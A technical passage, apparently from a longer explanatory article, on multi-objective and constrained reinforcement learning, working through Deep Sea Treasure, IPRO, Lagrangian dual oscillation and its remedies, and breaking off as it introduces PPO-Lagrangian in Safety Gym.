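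Van Moffaert and Nowé observed this in training. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, they ran Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action in each state, with ten evenly spread weights. Every run settled on the 1 or the 124. In terms of λ, eight of their weights are 3.5 or less and the other two are 8 or more, so a finer spread would not have helped. The two dives together have a hypervolume of 762, as Wiering and colleagues also measured. (Van Moffaert and Nowé give 768, which is the result of counting the overlap of the two rectangles twice.)

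Unlike a weighted sum, a step limit can recover every treasure on the front. Any limit k from 14 to 16 returns the treasure worth 50, and the table gives the range of limits for each of the others.

Weighted sums miss most of the front because of its shape. The best treasure rises slowly with the first few steps and steeply with the last few, so the best J1 is not a concave function of ε, and a straight line pushed against the front from outside touches it only at the ends. Papers use conflicting terms for this shape. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) calls the front "concave", after the dent in the region below it, whereas *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) calls it "strictly convex", after the curve itself.

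*Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* also lists the values for a second map. The treasures lie in the same places, but they are worth from 0.7 for the nearest to 23.7 for the farthest, and most of the increase comes early, with the fourth already worth 14. On this map the gain per extra step never rises along the front, so weights can select every treasure, although the eighth, worth 20.3, can at best tie with its neighbours. The widely used software library MO-Gymnasium loads this easier map by default in its *Deep-Sea-Treasure* environment, and users have to ask for the original. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a study of agents whose weights change over time, also used a redrawn map because weights can select only two policies on the original. A good score for a weighted sum on "Deep Sea Treasure"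 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which map was used.

### When randomising is not allowed

If the submarine's policy could choose a treasure at random before each dive, the front would be concave again, as in the earlier sections. Going for the 124 with probability 13/18 and for the 1 otherwise takes 14 steps on average and earns 89.8 on average, far more than the 50 that a single 14-step dive can earn. But 72 per cent of those dives take 19 steps and the rest earn only 1, so the policy is no use to an operator whose air supply lasts 14 steps.

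*Divide and Conquer*, the paper by Röpke and colleagues that supplies the main algorithm below, gives two more reasons for requiring deterministic policies. In safety-critical work, a random choice can have catastrophic results even if the average result is good, and doctors must be able to read and follow a medical treatment protocol.

A deterministic policy can recover some of the loss if it has memory. In their example, there is one state, in which the agent either collects a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or delivers one, for (0, 3). With γ = 0.9 and no memory, a deterministic agent can only collect forever, for a return of (30, 0), or deliver forever, for (0, 30). If it remembers its last action, it can alternate, for about (15.8, 14.2). At ε = 14, this raises the best J1 from 0 to 15.8, close to the 16 that a randomising policy achieves. Longer patterns can get arbitrarily close to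 16. Memory doesn't help the submarine, because each dive ends at one treasure, and a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment always reaches the same one.

Ruling out randomisation makes the constrained problem harder to solve. With a known model, it is a linear program if the policy can randomise, but it includes the knapsack problem if the policy must be deterministic. For example, suppose an agent passes a row of parcels and takes or leaves each one, where parcel i adds v_i to J1 and its weight w_i counts against J2. Maximising J1 under a weight limit then means finding the most valuable load that fits, which is NP-hard. If the agent can take one parcel with a probability between 0 and 1, the problem becomes easy, because the agent can take parcels in order of value per unit of weight and randomise over the first one that no longer fits.

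Röpke and colleagues cite proofs by Feinberg for policies without memory and by Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger for policies with memory. These proofs concern the worst case, and Röpke and colleagues add that mixed-integer programming often works in practice. Deep Sea Treasure is itself easy. The submarine can reach only about 60 cells, and for this reason Cassimon and colleagues doubt that the benchmark represents practical problems. Once Wiering and colleagues' agent had learned the map, an exact planner found all ten routes in under a second. The benchmark is a good test of whether a method can handle a non-concave front, but it reveals little about whether the method can learn anything difficult.

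### An early relative: thresholded lexicographic ordering

Reinforcement learning had a method based on levels long before IPRO. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) trace it to a 1998 paper by Gábor and colleagues. The user ranks the objectives and sets a threshold for each except the last. The method compares two policies on the first objective, treating any value above the threshold as equal to the threshold, and moves to the next objective only if the policies tie.

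Suppose a lexicographic ordering ranks J2 first, with a threshold of ε. All policies that reach ε then tie on J2, and the ordering selects one with the highest J1 among them. This is equivalent to the epsilon-constraint problem unless no policy reaches ε. In that case, the ordering selects a policy with the highest J2, while the constrained problem has no solution.

The learning algorithm applies this comparison in every state. It learns an action value for the first objective, caps it at the threshold, keeps the actions with the highest capped value, and uses the second objective to choose among them. If treasure ranks first, with a threshold of 50, and time second, the algorithm discards every move that ends at a smaller treasure and takes the fastest remaining route, which brings the submarine to the treasure worth 50 in 14 steps. Other thresholds give the other nine treasures. Tercan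 and Prabhu report that Vamplew and colleagues found the method clearly better than weighted sums on fronts of this shape.

They also found that it breaks down when rewards arrive before the end of an episode. Suppose time is ranked first, with a threshold of −14. Some treasure is within 14 steps of every cell, so all actions have the same cut-off value and none is discarded. The algorithm then chooses by treasure alone, and the submarine takes 19 steps to reach the treasure worth 124. This happens because the algorithm compares the threshold in each state with the steps still to come and ignores those already taken. Adding the step count to the state would fix this example but enlarge the state space.

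Random outcomes cause another error. Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 20 with equal probability and the threshold is 10. The expected return is 10, which meets the threshold. But Gábor and colleagues' update caps each return at the threshold before averaging, so it averages 0 and 10 and gets 5. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces this to an inequality that the update treats as an equation, and Tercan and Prabhu report that the resulting bias is worst with neural networks. They also found failures in ordinary control tasks where reaching a goal comes first and the quality of the route second. The algorithm may never reach the goal in these tasks, because the Bellman equation, on which Q-learning relies, doesn't hold for this ordering. They propose giving up action values and adjusting the policy itself, in directions that improve one objective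 without harming those ranked above it.

Later work has applied the idea with deep networks. For example, *gTLO* (2022) tests a generalised version on a non-concave Deep Sea Treasure map and a simulated metal-forming press.

### Evenly spaced levels on the treasure map

Even if a solver answers every constrained problem exactly, the treasures it finds depend on the constraint levels it is given. The useful step limits run from 1 to 19, and trying them all finds all ten treasures, with nine duplicates. Trying only the ten odd limits finds the treasure worth 16 twice (at k = 9 and k = 11) and misses the one worth 8. Constraining the treasure instead and minimising the steps works much worse with evenly spaced levels, because the treasure values are concentrated at the low end. Ten even levels from 1 to 124 find only the treasures worth 1, 16, 50, 74 and 124, and they find the 124 four times.

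Ties add to the waste, because at k = 12 the submarine can bump into a wall three times and still collect the treasure worth 16. Without one of the tie-breaking repairs from the first section, the solver may return a policy that takes more steps than necessary.

Because step counts are whole numbers, setting each new limit one step below the previous solution's count avoids duplicates. The first solution is the treasure worth 124, which takes 19 steps, so the next limit is 18. The solver then finds the treasure worth 74 in 17 steps, so the next limit is 16, and so on down to the treasure worth 1. With a solver that breaks ties properly, this takes ten solves for ten treasures. In most reinforcement learning problems, however, returns are averages and have no smallest gap. A user who stops halfway will also have found every solution in the slow half of the front but none in the fast half.

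### IPRO with two objectives

Röpke and colleagues' Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO) chooses each new constraint level based on the results so far. C-MORL, a later case, sets its levels relative to a policy it has already trained.

1. Maximise each objective separately. The two results span a bounding box that contains the whole front.
2. Take the rectangle with the largest area, at first the whole box, and query its lower corner: find a Pareto optimal policy that is better than the corner on both objectives, or establish that none exists.
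3. If the query succeeds, delete the part of the rectangle that the new policy dominates. Delete also the part that is better than the new policy on both objectives, since no policy can be there. Two smaller rectangles remain, one on each side of the new point.
4. If the query fails, delete the whole rectangle.
5. Repeat until the possible error is below a chosen tolerance τ.

A query is an epsilon-constraint problem that also sets a lower bound on J1. The constraint level ε is the corner's J2 value, and the lower bound makes the query fail when the rectangle contains no new solution.

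For the submarine, the first step finds (124, −19) and (1, −1), so the box has its lower corner at (1, −19) and its upper corner at (124, −1). Several treasures may lie beyond a queried corner. The run below assumes that the solver returns the most central one, which the Chebyshev function will define exactly.

| Query | Lower corner | Area of rectangle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −19) | 2,214 | (50, −14) |
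| 2 | (1, −14) | 637 | (16, −9) |
| 3 | (50, −19) | 370 | (74, −17) |
| 4 | (16, −14) | 170 | (24, −13) |
| 5 | (1, −9) | 120 | (8, −8) |
| 6 | (74, −19) | 100 | none |

After the two initial solves and five queries, the hypervolume is 1145 out of 1155. An even grid with seven step limits reaches 1102. IPRO needs 17 queries to finish with a tolerance of zero. Eight find the treasures left after the initial solves, and nine fail, one for each gap between neighbouring treasures.

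### The error bound and the number of queries

Every policy that IPRO has not yet found lies below the upper corner of some remaining rectangle. Röpke and colleagues use this to bound the error. They measure the distance from each upper corner to the nearest policy already found, and the largest of these distances is the bound. The distance between two points is the larger of their differences on the two objectives. With two objectives, each corner's distance is the length of its rectangle's shorter side. After the first query, the rectangles measure 49 by 13 and 74 by 5, so the bound is 13.

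Röpke and colleagues state their theorem for absolute differences, and in that form the treasure map is a counterexample. After the first query, the undiscovered policy (74, −17) differs by 24 from its nearest found neighbour, (50, −14), which is more than the bound of 13. The theorem holds if the error counts only the objectives on which the missing policy is better. By that measure, (74, −17) is only 2 away from (124, −19), because it takes two fewer steps, and the largest error on the map is 6. This one-sided measure also makes more sense for a user, who loses nothing on objectives where the found policy is better. Under either measure, the bound compares treasure with steps directly, so changing the units changes the bound.

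The number of queries has a limit too. Divide the range of each objective by τ and round up, which gives k1 and k2 for two objectives. For d objectives the limit is

k1 × k2 × … × kd − (k1 − 1) × (k2 − 1) × … × (kd − 1),

and for two it becomes k1k2 − (k1 − 1)(k2 − 1) = k1 + k2 − 1.

The limit follows from covering the box with a grid of k1 by k2 square cells of side τ. No cell that contains a Pareto optimal result can lie both above and to the right of another such cell. Of any two cells on the same rising diagonal, one is always above and to the right of the other, so each of the grid's k1 + k2 − 1 diagonals can hold at most one result. Röpke and colleagues show that the worst sequence consists entirely of successful queries, so failed queries don't raise the limit.

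At τ = 1 the limit for the submarine is 123 + 18 − 1 = 140, far above the 17 queries the run takes. An even grid has a better worst case. If the levels for J2 are τ apart, any policy on the front has a level at most τ below its own J2, and the solution at that level has at least as much J1. So k2 solves, 18 for the submarine, guarantee a one-sided error of at most τ. With two objectives, IPRO's advantage is that it finds the large pieces of the front first and gives a user who stops early a bound on what is missing.

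### How a solver answers a query

A CMDP solver can answer each query by maximising J1 + J2 subject to J1 and J2 each exceeding the corner by at least τ. As with the small bonus for J2 in the first section, every solution is Pareto optimal, so it doesn't matter which tied solution the solver returns. If the CMDP is infeasible, the query fails, and IPRO can miss only policies within τ of those it has already found. For policies that can randomise in a known finite model, solving each problem takes polynomial time, as does computing the whole front for a fixed number of objectives.

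This solver would make slow progress on the treasure map. Among the points better than the corner (1, −19) on both objectives, (74, −17) has the highest sum, so the first query would return a point right next to a known end of the front. The second query would return the treasure worth 50, and the third the one worth 24. Progress is slow because the objective inside the permitted region is still a weighted sum, which favours the ends of a non-concave front.

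In their experiments Röpke and colleagues instead maximised an augmented Chebyshev function. For a corner (r1, r2) it is

min(c1(J1 − r1), c2(J2 − r2)) + ρ [c1(J1 − r1) + c2(J2 − r2)],

where c1 and c2 are one over the range of each objective and ρ is a small number. The first term is the smaller of the two scaled improvements over the corner. Among the treasures beyond (1, −19), the 50 has improvements of 0.40 and 0.28 and the 74 has 0.59 and 0.11, so the 50 wins. The run in the table above used this first term alone.

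The second term breaks ties in favour of Pareto optimal policies, but it can also favour a policy outside the region. Late in the run, IPRO queries the corner (1, −7), and treasures 2 and 3 lie in the region beyond it. With ρ = 0.1 and ranges of 123 and 18, these score 0.031 and 0.029, while treasure 1, which has been known from the start, scores 0.033. A perfect maximiser would return treasure 1, so IPRO would count the query as a failure and miss the other two. The experiments used a looser box, from (0, −50) to (124, −1), and with those ranges treasure 3 scores highest by a clear margin.

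The function is not a sum of rewards over time, so standard algorithms can't maximise it directly. Van Moffaert and Nowé had already tried a Chebyshev function with ten fixed weights in Q-learning and reached a hypervolume of 957, better than weighted sums but well short of the full front. Röpke and colleagues add the reward collected so far to what the agent observes, which also supplies the memory that deterministic policies need. They then adapt three common deep learning algorithms: DQN, which learns action values, and A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy along an estimated gradient.

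### Results on three benchmarks

Röpke and colleagues compared IPRO with two weight-based methods, GPI-LS and Envelope Q-learning, and with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which train a single network to aim for a requested pair of returns. The table shows the shift needed to reach any policy that a method missed, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
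|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

On the treasure map, IPRO with PPO or DQN found the whole front in every run. GPI-LS did better than theory might suggest, since finding only the treasures worth 1 and 124 would leave an error of 10 (the 16 takes ten fewer steps to reach than the 124). Röpke and colleagues let each method keep every good policy it found in evaluations during training, and GPI-LS probably picked up some middle treasures that way. Envelope's average has a standard deviation of 46.8, which is possible only if at least one of the five runs missed the 124.

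PCN also recovered the whole front, and with fewer samples, because it learns many policies at once while IPRO learns one per query. PPO's settings on this map allow 30,000 steps of online learning. If each query uses that many, the 17 queries of an exact run take about half a million steps on a map with 60 cells. However, PCN gives no guarantee about any policies it has missed.

Minecart has three objectives, two kinds of ore and fuel, and was designed so that weighted sums can reach its whole front. As expected, GPI-LS and Envelope have the smallest errors there. IPRO came close on hypervolume, and with A2C or PPO it beat the other methods on the largest loss a user could suffer, measured over randomly drawn preferences that may be non-linear. IPRO with DQN did badly, possibly because Minecart is random and the DQN version uses the reward collected in the current episode where the formula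 calls for its average. MO-Reacher, a robot arm with four targets, is deterministic, and weighted sums can reach most of its front. IPRO with A2C had the smallest error there but needed more samples than its rivals. The true front is unknown for both benchmarks, so the errors are relative to the best policies that any of the compared methods found.

### What a wrong answer does to the guarantee

IPRO's theorems assume that every query gets a correct answer, but training doesn't guarantee this. A training run may return a policy that isn't on the front, or fail to find a policy that exists. To correct such errors, Röpke and colleagues record all queries and answers and backtrack when a new result contradicts an old one.

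Suppose the first query, at (1, −19), returns a dive that takes 15 steps to collect the treasure worth 16. IPRO then wrongly rules out any dive that is faster and collects more treasure than (16, −15). The largest remaining rectangle has its lower corner at (16, −19), and a correct answer there is (50, −14). This beats (16, −15) on both objectives, so the first answer must be wrong. IPRO replaces the first query's answer with (50, −14) and replays the rest of the record. It reuses an old success wherever that policy lies beyond one of the new corners, and an old failure wherever a new corner is at least as demanding as the one that failed. This keeps most of the training already done.

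A missed policy is harder to catch. Suppose the first query correctly returns (50, −14) and the second, at (1, −14), fails because training stopped too soon. IPRO deletes the rectangle and with it the six treasures from 2 to 24. All later queries lie on the other side of the treasure worth 50, where every dive takes at least 14 steps, so none of their results can beat the corner (1, −14) on both objectives. No contradiction arises, and the error bound doesn't reflect the loss. With two objectives, the same argument applies to any false failure between two correct points. With three or more, the regions beyond different corners overlap, so a later result may reveal the mistake. For two, the only protection is to train longer, or several times, before accepting a failure. In the exact run on the treasure map, that would apply to nine of the 17 queries.

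## The monitoring problem: when no fixed weighting yields the required policy

Weighted sums missed most of the treasures because the submarine could not randomise. If an agent may randomise, the front is concave and every point on it maximises J1 + λJ2 for some λ. A learner that knows this λ can still learn the wrong policy, because other policies may maximise the same sum. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every policy maximises this sum.

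### An agent with two quotas

An agent monitors two regions, R1 and R2, which it can only reach through a third place, R0. From R0 it must move to R1 or R2 at the next step. From either region it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible in R0. The returns are long-run averages per step, so V0, V1 and V2 are the shares of time spent in R0, R1 and R2. The problem is to maximise V0 subject to V1 ≥ 1/3 and V2 ≥ 1/3.

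The quotas take up two thirds of the time, so V0 can't exceed 1/3. An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step reaches this limit. It enters R1 on half of its visits to R0 and leaves R1 on half of its steps there. Over a long run it enters R1 as often as it leaves, so V1 = V0, and the same holds for R2. A biased coin also works if the agent goes from R0 to R1 with probability p, leaves R1 with probability p and leaves R2 with probability 1 − p, for any p strictly between 0 and 1. Without memory, the agent has to randomise, because a fixed choice in each region eventually keeps it out of one of the regions for good.

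With two constraints there are two multipliers, and the Lagrangian is V0 + λ1(V1 − 1/3) + λ2(V2 − 1/3). Apart from a constant, each step earns 1 in R0, λ1 in R1 and λ2 in R2. The best policy depends on the multipliers as follows:

- If both are below 1, the agent returns to R0 at every second step. The two regions share the other half of its time, which is less than the two thirds they need.
- If either is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the higher multiplier and V0 is 0. If the multipliers are equal, it may settle in either.
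- If one is exactly 1 and the other is lower, the agent can divide its time between R0 and one region but neglects the other.
- If both are exactly 1, every step earns the same, so all policies tie. The fair coin is one of them, and so is staying in R1 forever.

### What a zero duality gap leaves open

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that constraints can specify tasks that no fixed weighting of the rewards can. They also conclude that dual methods, which solve a weighted problem and then adjust the weights, do not in general converge to an optimal policy. Both conclusions seem to conflict with the same four researchers' 2019 proof that constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap.

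The theorem holds here. With both multipliers at 1, the maximum of the Lagrangian is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which equals the best constrained value. With both at 0.9 the maximum is 0.35, and with both at 1.1 it is about 0.37. Minimising over the multipliers therefore gives the right multipliers and the right value, but it doesn't give a policy.

When the duality gap is zero, an optimal policy for the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier. The policy meets the constraints, so its Lagrangian is at least its J1, which equals the maximum of the Lagrangian. But a policy that violates the constraint can reach the same maximum with a higher J1, so a maximiser is guaranteed to be optimal only when it is unique. At least in finite problems, the maximiser cannot be unique when the constrained problem requires a randomised policy, because maximising the Lagrangian is an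 unconstrained problem and always has a deterministic solution. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be widespread.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reaches the first conclusion for a wider class of problems, which includes constrained problems. The goals in this class are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and action, and the paper shows that a reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express such goals in general.

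In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a fixed weight is enough, and trace the term to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. Their example has a left and a right state, a discount factor of 0.25 and the constraint J2 ≥ 0. Each step in the right state adds 1 to both returns, and the agent never leaves it. In the left state the agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to J1 and takes 1 from J2. If the agent starts on the left with probability 7/9, the only optimal policy stays there with probability 1/2 at each step. If it starts on the left with probability 5/6, it has to stay with probability 2/3. The optimal multiplier is 2 in both cases, and at that value all policies have the same weighted return, so knowing the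 multiplier doesn't help in choosing between 1/2 and 2/3.

### The same defect with two objectives

The three-action example shows what this does to a learner that adjusts λ as it goes. At ε = 7 the best policy plays B with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4, for returns of (4.8, 7). B alone maximises the Lagrangian for λ between 0.4 and 1.6, and C alone does so above 1.6. Suppose the learner finds the exact maximiser each time, then makes a dual update with step size 0.1, starting from λ = 1.55:

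| λ | Policy | J1 | J2 | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 | B | 8 | 5 | +0.2 |
| 1.75 | C | 0 | 10 | −0.3 |
| 1.45 | B | 8 | 5 | +0.2 |
| 1.65 | C | 0 | 10 | −0.3 |
| 1.35 | B | 8 | 5 | +0.2 |

The last update brings λ back to 1.55, and the cycle starts again. None of the policies is optimal, but over the five rounds J2 averages exactly 7 and J1 exactly 4.8.

Each update adds 0.1 times the shortfall to λ, so if λ returns to its starting value, the shortfalls must add up to zero. Since the learner plays only B and C, it must play them in the ratio 3 to 2, which is the optimal mixture. A smaller step size doesn't stop the cycle. With a step size of 0.01, λ stays within 0.03 of 1.6, but the policy still switches between B and C, and J2 still jumps between 5 and 10.

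Most learners improve the policy by a small gradient step between dual updates instead of computing the exact maximiser. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tried this on the monitoring problem for 400,000 runs of ten steps each. The policy still switched between always leaving R1 and always staying there, but it now lagged behind λ1. In the episode they plot, λ1 rose above 1 after about 382,000 runs, and the policy switched only after about 390,000. The multiplier kept growing in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger than with exact maximisation. Neural networks add further causes of oscillation, as the Safety Gym experiments show.

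A user who stops training and keeps the latest policy therefore gets B or C, depending on when training stops. The three main remedies differ in what the user has to store and run afterwards.

### Keeping the dual update running

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and make it part of the deployed agent. They treat the multiplier as an additional part of the state, so that a single policy π(a | s, λ) chooses actions from the ordinary state and the current λ. With one constraint, their algorithm, A-CRL, works as follows:

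1. For training, draw states and multipliers at random and use any reinforcement learning method to maximise the reward r1 + λ(r2 − ε), with λ held fixed within each problem.
2. For deployment, start with λ = 0 and run the trained policy for a fixed number of steps, called an epoch.
3. Make a dual update with step size η, comparing the average second reward over the epoch with ε, and repeat from step 2.

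Their theorem, which covers long-run average rewards, assumes that some policy strictly satisfies the constraint and that r2 never differs from ε by more than B. It also assumes that the average of r2 over an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's J2, and that the policy maximises the Lagrangian at every λ that arises. Under these assumptions, the long-run average of r2 is at least ε with probability 1, and the expected long-run average of r1 is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. With several constraints, the proof requires B to bound the length of the vector of shortfalls.

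In the three-action example, the trained policy is a lookup rule that plays A below 0.4, B from 0.4 to 1.6, and C above 1.6. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes their per-step averages equal the earlier discounted returns. The largest possible difference from ε = 7 is then 7, which occurs when the agent plays A. At η = 0.1, the theorem therefore allows a loss of up to 0.1 × 7²/2 = 2.45, though the actual long-run loss is zero.

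The agent falls behind at the start. Because λ begins at 0, it equals η times the total shortfall so far, as long as it is never clipped at zero. In the example λ never exceeds 1.8, so the total shortfall never exceeds 18 and the average after K epochs is at most 18/K below the level. Getting within 0.1 of the level can therefore take up to 180 epochs. A step size of 0.01 cuts the permitted loss in J1 to 0.245 but raises this limit to 1,620 epochs.

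The multiplier thus acts as a memory of how far behind the agent is. An agent with memory can also solve the monitoring problem without randomness. If it repeats the sequence R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place. In a larger version, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained an agent to move around a square with four regions and spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in them. They trained it for a million policy-gradient iterations without dual updates, then ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps with the dual update switched on. The agent met all four requirements in every run.

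A-CRL can trace a whole front with one trained network. The term −λε in the training reward is the same for every policy, so the trained policy doesn't depend on ε, and each frontier point needs only its own value of ε in step 3. However, the user has to keep measuring r2 after deployment, and the guarantee covers only the long run. A long-run guarantee suits a patrol robot that works for months, provided λ carries over from one shift to the next, but is little use for a robot that makes a single delivery.

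### Deploying a mixture of past policies

The other way to use the averages is to store the policies from training and draw one at random at the start of each run. Many of the standard convergence proofs for dual methods concern this mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing every intermediate policy takes a lot of memory, and that the policy drawn for a given run may violate the constraint badly.

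*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* (Sengupta, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a simulated warehouse. The agent frees up storage space by choosing which containers, called totes, to empty into others, and whether people or robots should do it. J1 is the number of totes emptied per hour. Four constraints limit the number of large totes on the floor and the workloads of the human and robot stations, and require enough source totes for each destination tote. In every round, a Q-learning network trains on the current weighted reward for 30 episodes of ten simulated days. The algorithm then measures the constraints and updates the multipliers. By a theorem on repeated games, the mixture of all rounds' policies approaches the constrained optimum if each round's training comes close to the best response.

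The multipliers for large totes and robot capacity stayed at zero, while the other two oscillated strongly. The mixture moved towards meeting all four constraints, but totes per hour fell somewhat. Sengupta and colleagues warn that the mixture's average can hide serious violations. They describe an agent that should stay in a safe middle region but has learned some policies that stray to the left and others that stray to the right. If the two errors cancel in the average, the mixture appears to satisfy the constraint even though every policy in it enters a danger zone.

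In practice they also found single policies that met all four constraints, consistently across 20 random seeds. One of these emptied 20.5 totes per hour, compared with 9.2 for random actions and 61.8 for a policy trained without constraints, which exceeded the human stations' capacity by 563 units. The single policy was not optimal. It left 83 units of human capacity unused, so using the unconstrained policy in one run out of eight would still meet every constraint on average. By the reported figures, this would raise output to about 25.7 totes per hour, although it would heavily overload the human stations in those runs.

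To get a single policy with a guarantee, Sengupta and colleagues change the penalty so that exceeding a requirement earns no credit. A surplus in one round can then no longer cancel a shortfall in another, and they show that at least one round's policy has a Lagrangian value close to the optimum. In the three-action example, the best response to any λ above 1.6 would then be the required 60:40 mixture, because falling short would add more penalty than J1 and exceeding the level would only reduce J1. But this penalty is not a sum of rewards over time, so each round becomes a harder problem than ordinary reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent that plays one fixed action per state could still return only B or C.

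Storage need not be a serious obstacle with two objectives. Once the user has measured the returns of all stored policies, choosing the best mixture is a small linear program with two constraints: the probabilities must sum to 1 and J2 must reach ε. By the counting argument from the three-action example, a mixture of two policies is enough, and it does at least as well as the full mixture if the full mixture reaches ε. Neighbouring frontier points can often use the same two policies. The warehouse example, with four constraints, might need five policies.

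If each point must be a single policy, averaging the parameters of two networks generally won't produce it, because this doesn't average their behaviour. When the environment model is small and known, averaging the two policies' occupancy measures and converting the result back to action probabilities gives the right policy. For large networks, one could record runs of the mixture and train a new network to imitate the recorded actions. This estimates the same probabilities, but imitation errors can change both returns.

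### Regularising the Lagrangian

The remaining remedy is to remove the tie, commonly by adding τ times the policy's entropy to the objective, where entropy measures how random the choice of action is and τ is a small positive number. The policy that maximises this new objective is unique and changes smoothly with λ. In the three-action example, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp((r1 + λr2)/τ).

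With τ = 0.05, this policy plays B and C in the required 60:40 ratio at λ ≈ 1.559 and almost never plays A. The dual update from the table, again starting at 1.55 with a step size of 0.1, now moves λ to 1.561, 1.559 and 1.560 and settles. J2 goes from 6.89 to 7.02 and then to 7.00, and the last policy is the one to keep.

Choosing τ requires a compromise between keeping J1 high and keeping the dual update stable. At τ = 0.5 the policy plays A about 10 per cent of the time, and at J2 = 7 its J1 is 4.2 instead of 4.8. At τ = 0.01 this loss is negligible, but the policy reacts so sharply to λ that the dual update overshoots unless its step size is below about 0.033, so the oscillation returns at the original step size of 0.1. The monitoring problem happens to avoid this compromise because, with both multipliers at 1, any entropy bonus selects the fair coin, which is exactly the required policy.

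Ding and colleagues add an entropy term and τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, which gives it a unique saddle point, a policy and a multiplier that are each the best response to the other. Their method, RPG-PD, updates both at the same time. For a target error α, they prove that after roughly 1/α⁶ updates, every later policy is within α of the best J1 and misses the level by at most α. Halving the error therefore takes about 64 times as many updates. The λ² term also shifts the solution, leaving J2 about τλ below the level. Training with a slightly higher level corrects this, and they prove that the last policy can then fully meet the original constraint.

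Their second method, OPG-PD, needs no regularisation. It takes a trial step using the previous gradient, measures the gradient there, and then steps from the original point using the new gradient. This damps the cycling, and the distance to the set of optimal solutions shrinks by a constant factor per update. However, the proof requires every state to have a positive starting probability and all optimal policies to visit the states equally often. Lu and colleagues also point out that the constants in the rate may be unbounded. In a small test, Ding and colleagues found that the last policy of an ordinary dual method violated the constraint. Both new methods met it, and RPG-PD earned slightly less reward because of its regularisation.

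Lu and colleagues reduce the computation required. If their method solves the regularised problem accurately before each dual update, it needs roughly 1/α² policy-gradient evaluations, so halving the error takes four times as many. With only one policy update per dual update and a well-trained starting policy, it needs roughly 1/α^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. The method ends by fixing λ and training one policy for it. They tested it on a choice between two actions with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a level of 0.7, where the best policy plays the second action 70 per cent of the time. An ordinary dual method kept oscillating for 1,000 iterations, while theirs converged. Theirs also converged fastest among the methods compared on two grid worlds with 21 and 25 states.

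Sometimes the stored policy must also be deterministic. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) presents C-PG for this case, an algorithm that likewise regularises the Lagrangian to obtain a guarantee for the last policy. Requiring a deterministic policy can lower the best achievable J1, whichever algorithm is used. At ε = 7 in the three-action example, the only deterministic policy without memory that reaches the level is C, so J1 falls from 4.8 to 0.

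Of the three remedies, only regularisation directly produces a single policy for each frontier point, and that policy can run without a multiplier or a random draw. It requires a separate training run for each level, a τ small enough not to distort the front, and dual steps small enough for that τ. The convergence proofs of Ding and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues cover finite problems and softmax policies whose logits are linear in fixed features, but not deep networks. Lu and colleagues leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

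## Safety Gym: oscillation in Lagrangian training and PID control of the multiplier

In the monitoring problem, the dual update cycled even when the Lagrangian was maximised exactly. Training a neural network adds further causes of oscillation. Researchers have studied these mostly by running an algorithm called PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI introduced in 2019.

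### Robots, goals and hazards

In a Safety Gym task, a robot moves across an open floor towards a goal. It earns a small reward for getting closer and a large one for arriving. The simulator then places a new goal, and the episode continues until step 1,000. Hazards lie at random positions, often on the way to the goal. Touching one adds to the episode's cost but doesn't necessarily slow the robot. The robots range from Point, little more than a moving dot, to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints.

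J1 is the expected reward and J2 is minus the expected total cost of an episode, so a cost limit of 50 means ε = −50. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used limits from 25 for the simplest robot to 200 for one of the Doggo tasks. Robots trained without a constraint far exceeded all of these limits.

### How PPO-Lagrangian works

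Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy in small steps. For each recorded action, it estimates its advantage, or how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update.

PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost and a multiplier. Each round has four steps:

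1. Run the current policy for a batch of time steps and compute the average episode cost Ĉ.
2. Make a dual update, λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(Ĉ − d)), where d is the cost limit and K_I is the step size.
3. Compute a reward advantage A^r and a cost advantage A^c for each action, and make a PPO update with the combined advantage A^r − λA^c.
4. Update the two critics, the networks that predict future reward and future cost and from which the advantages come.

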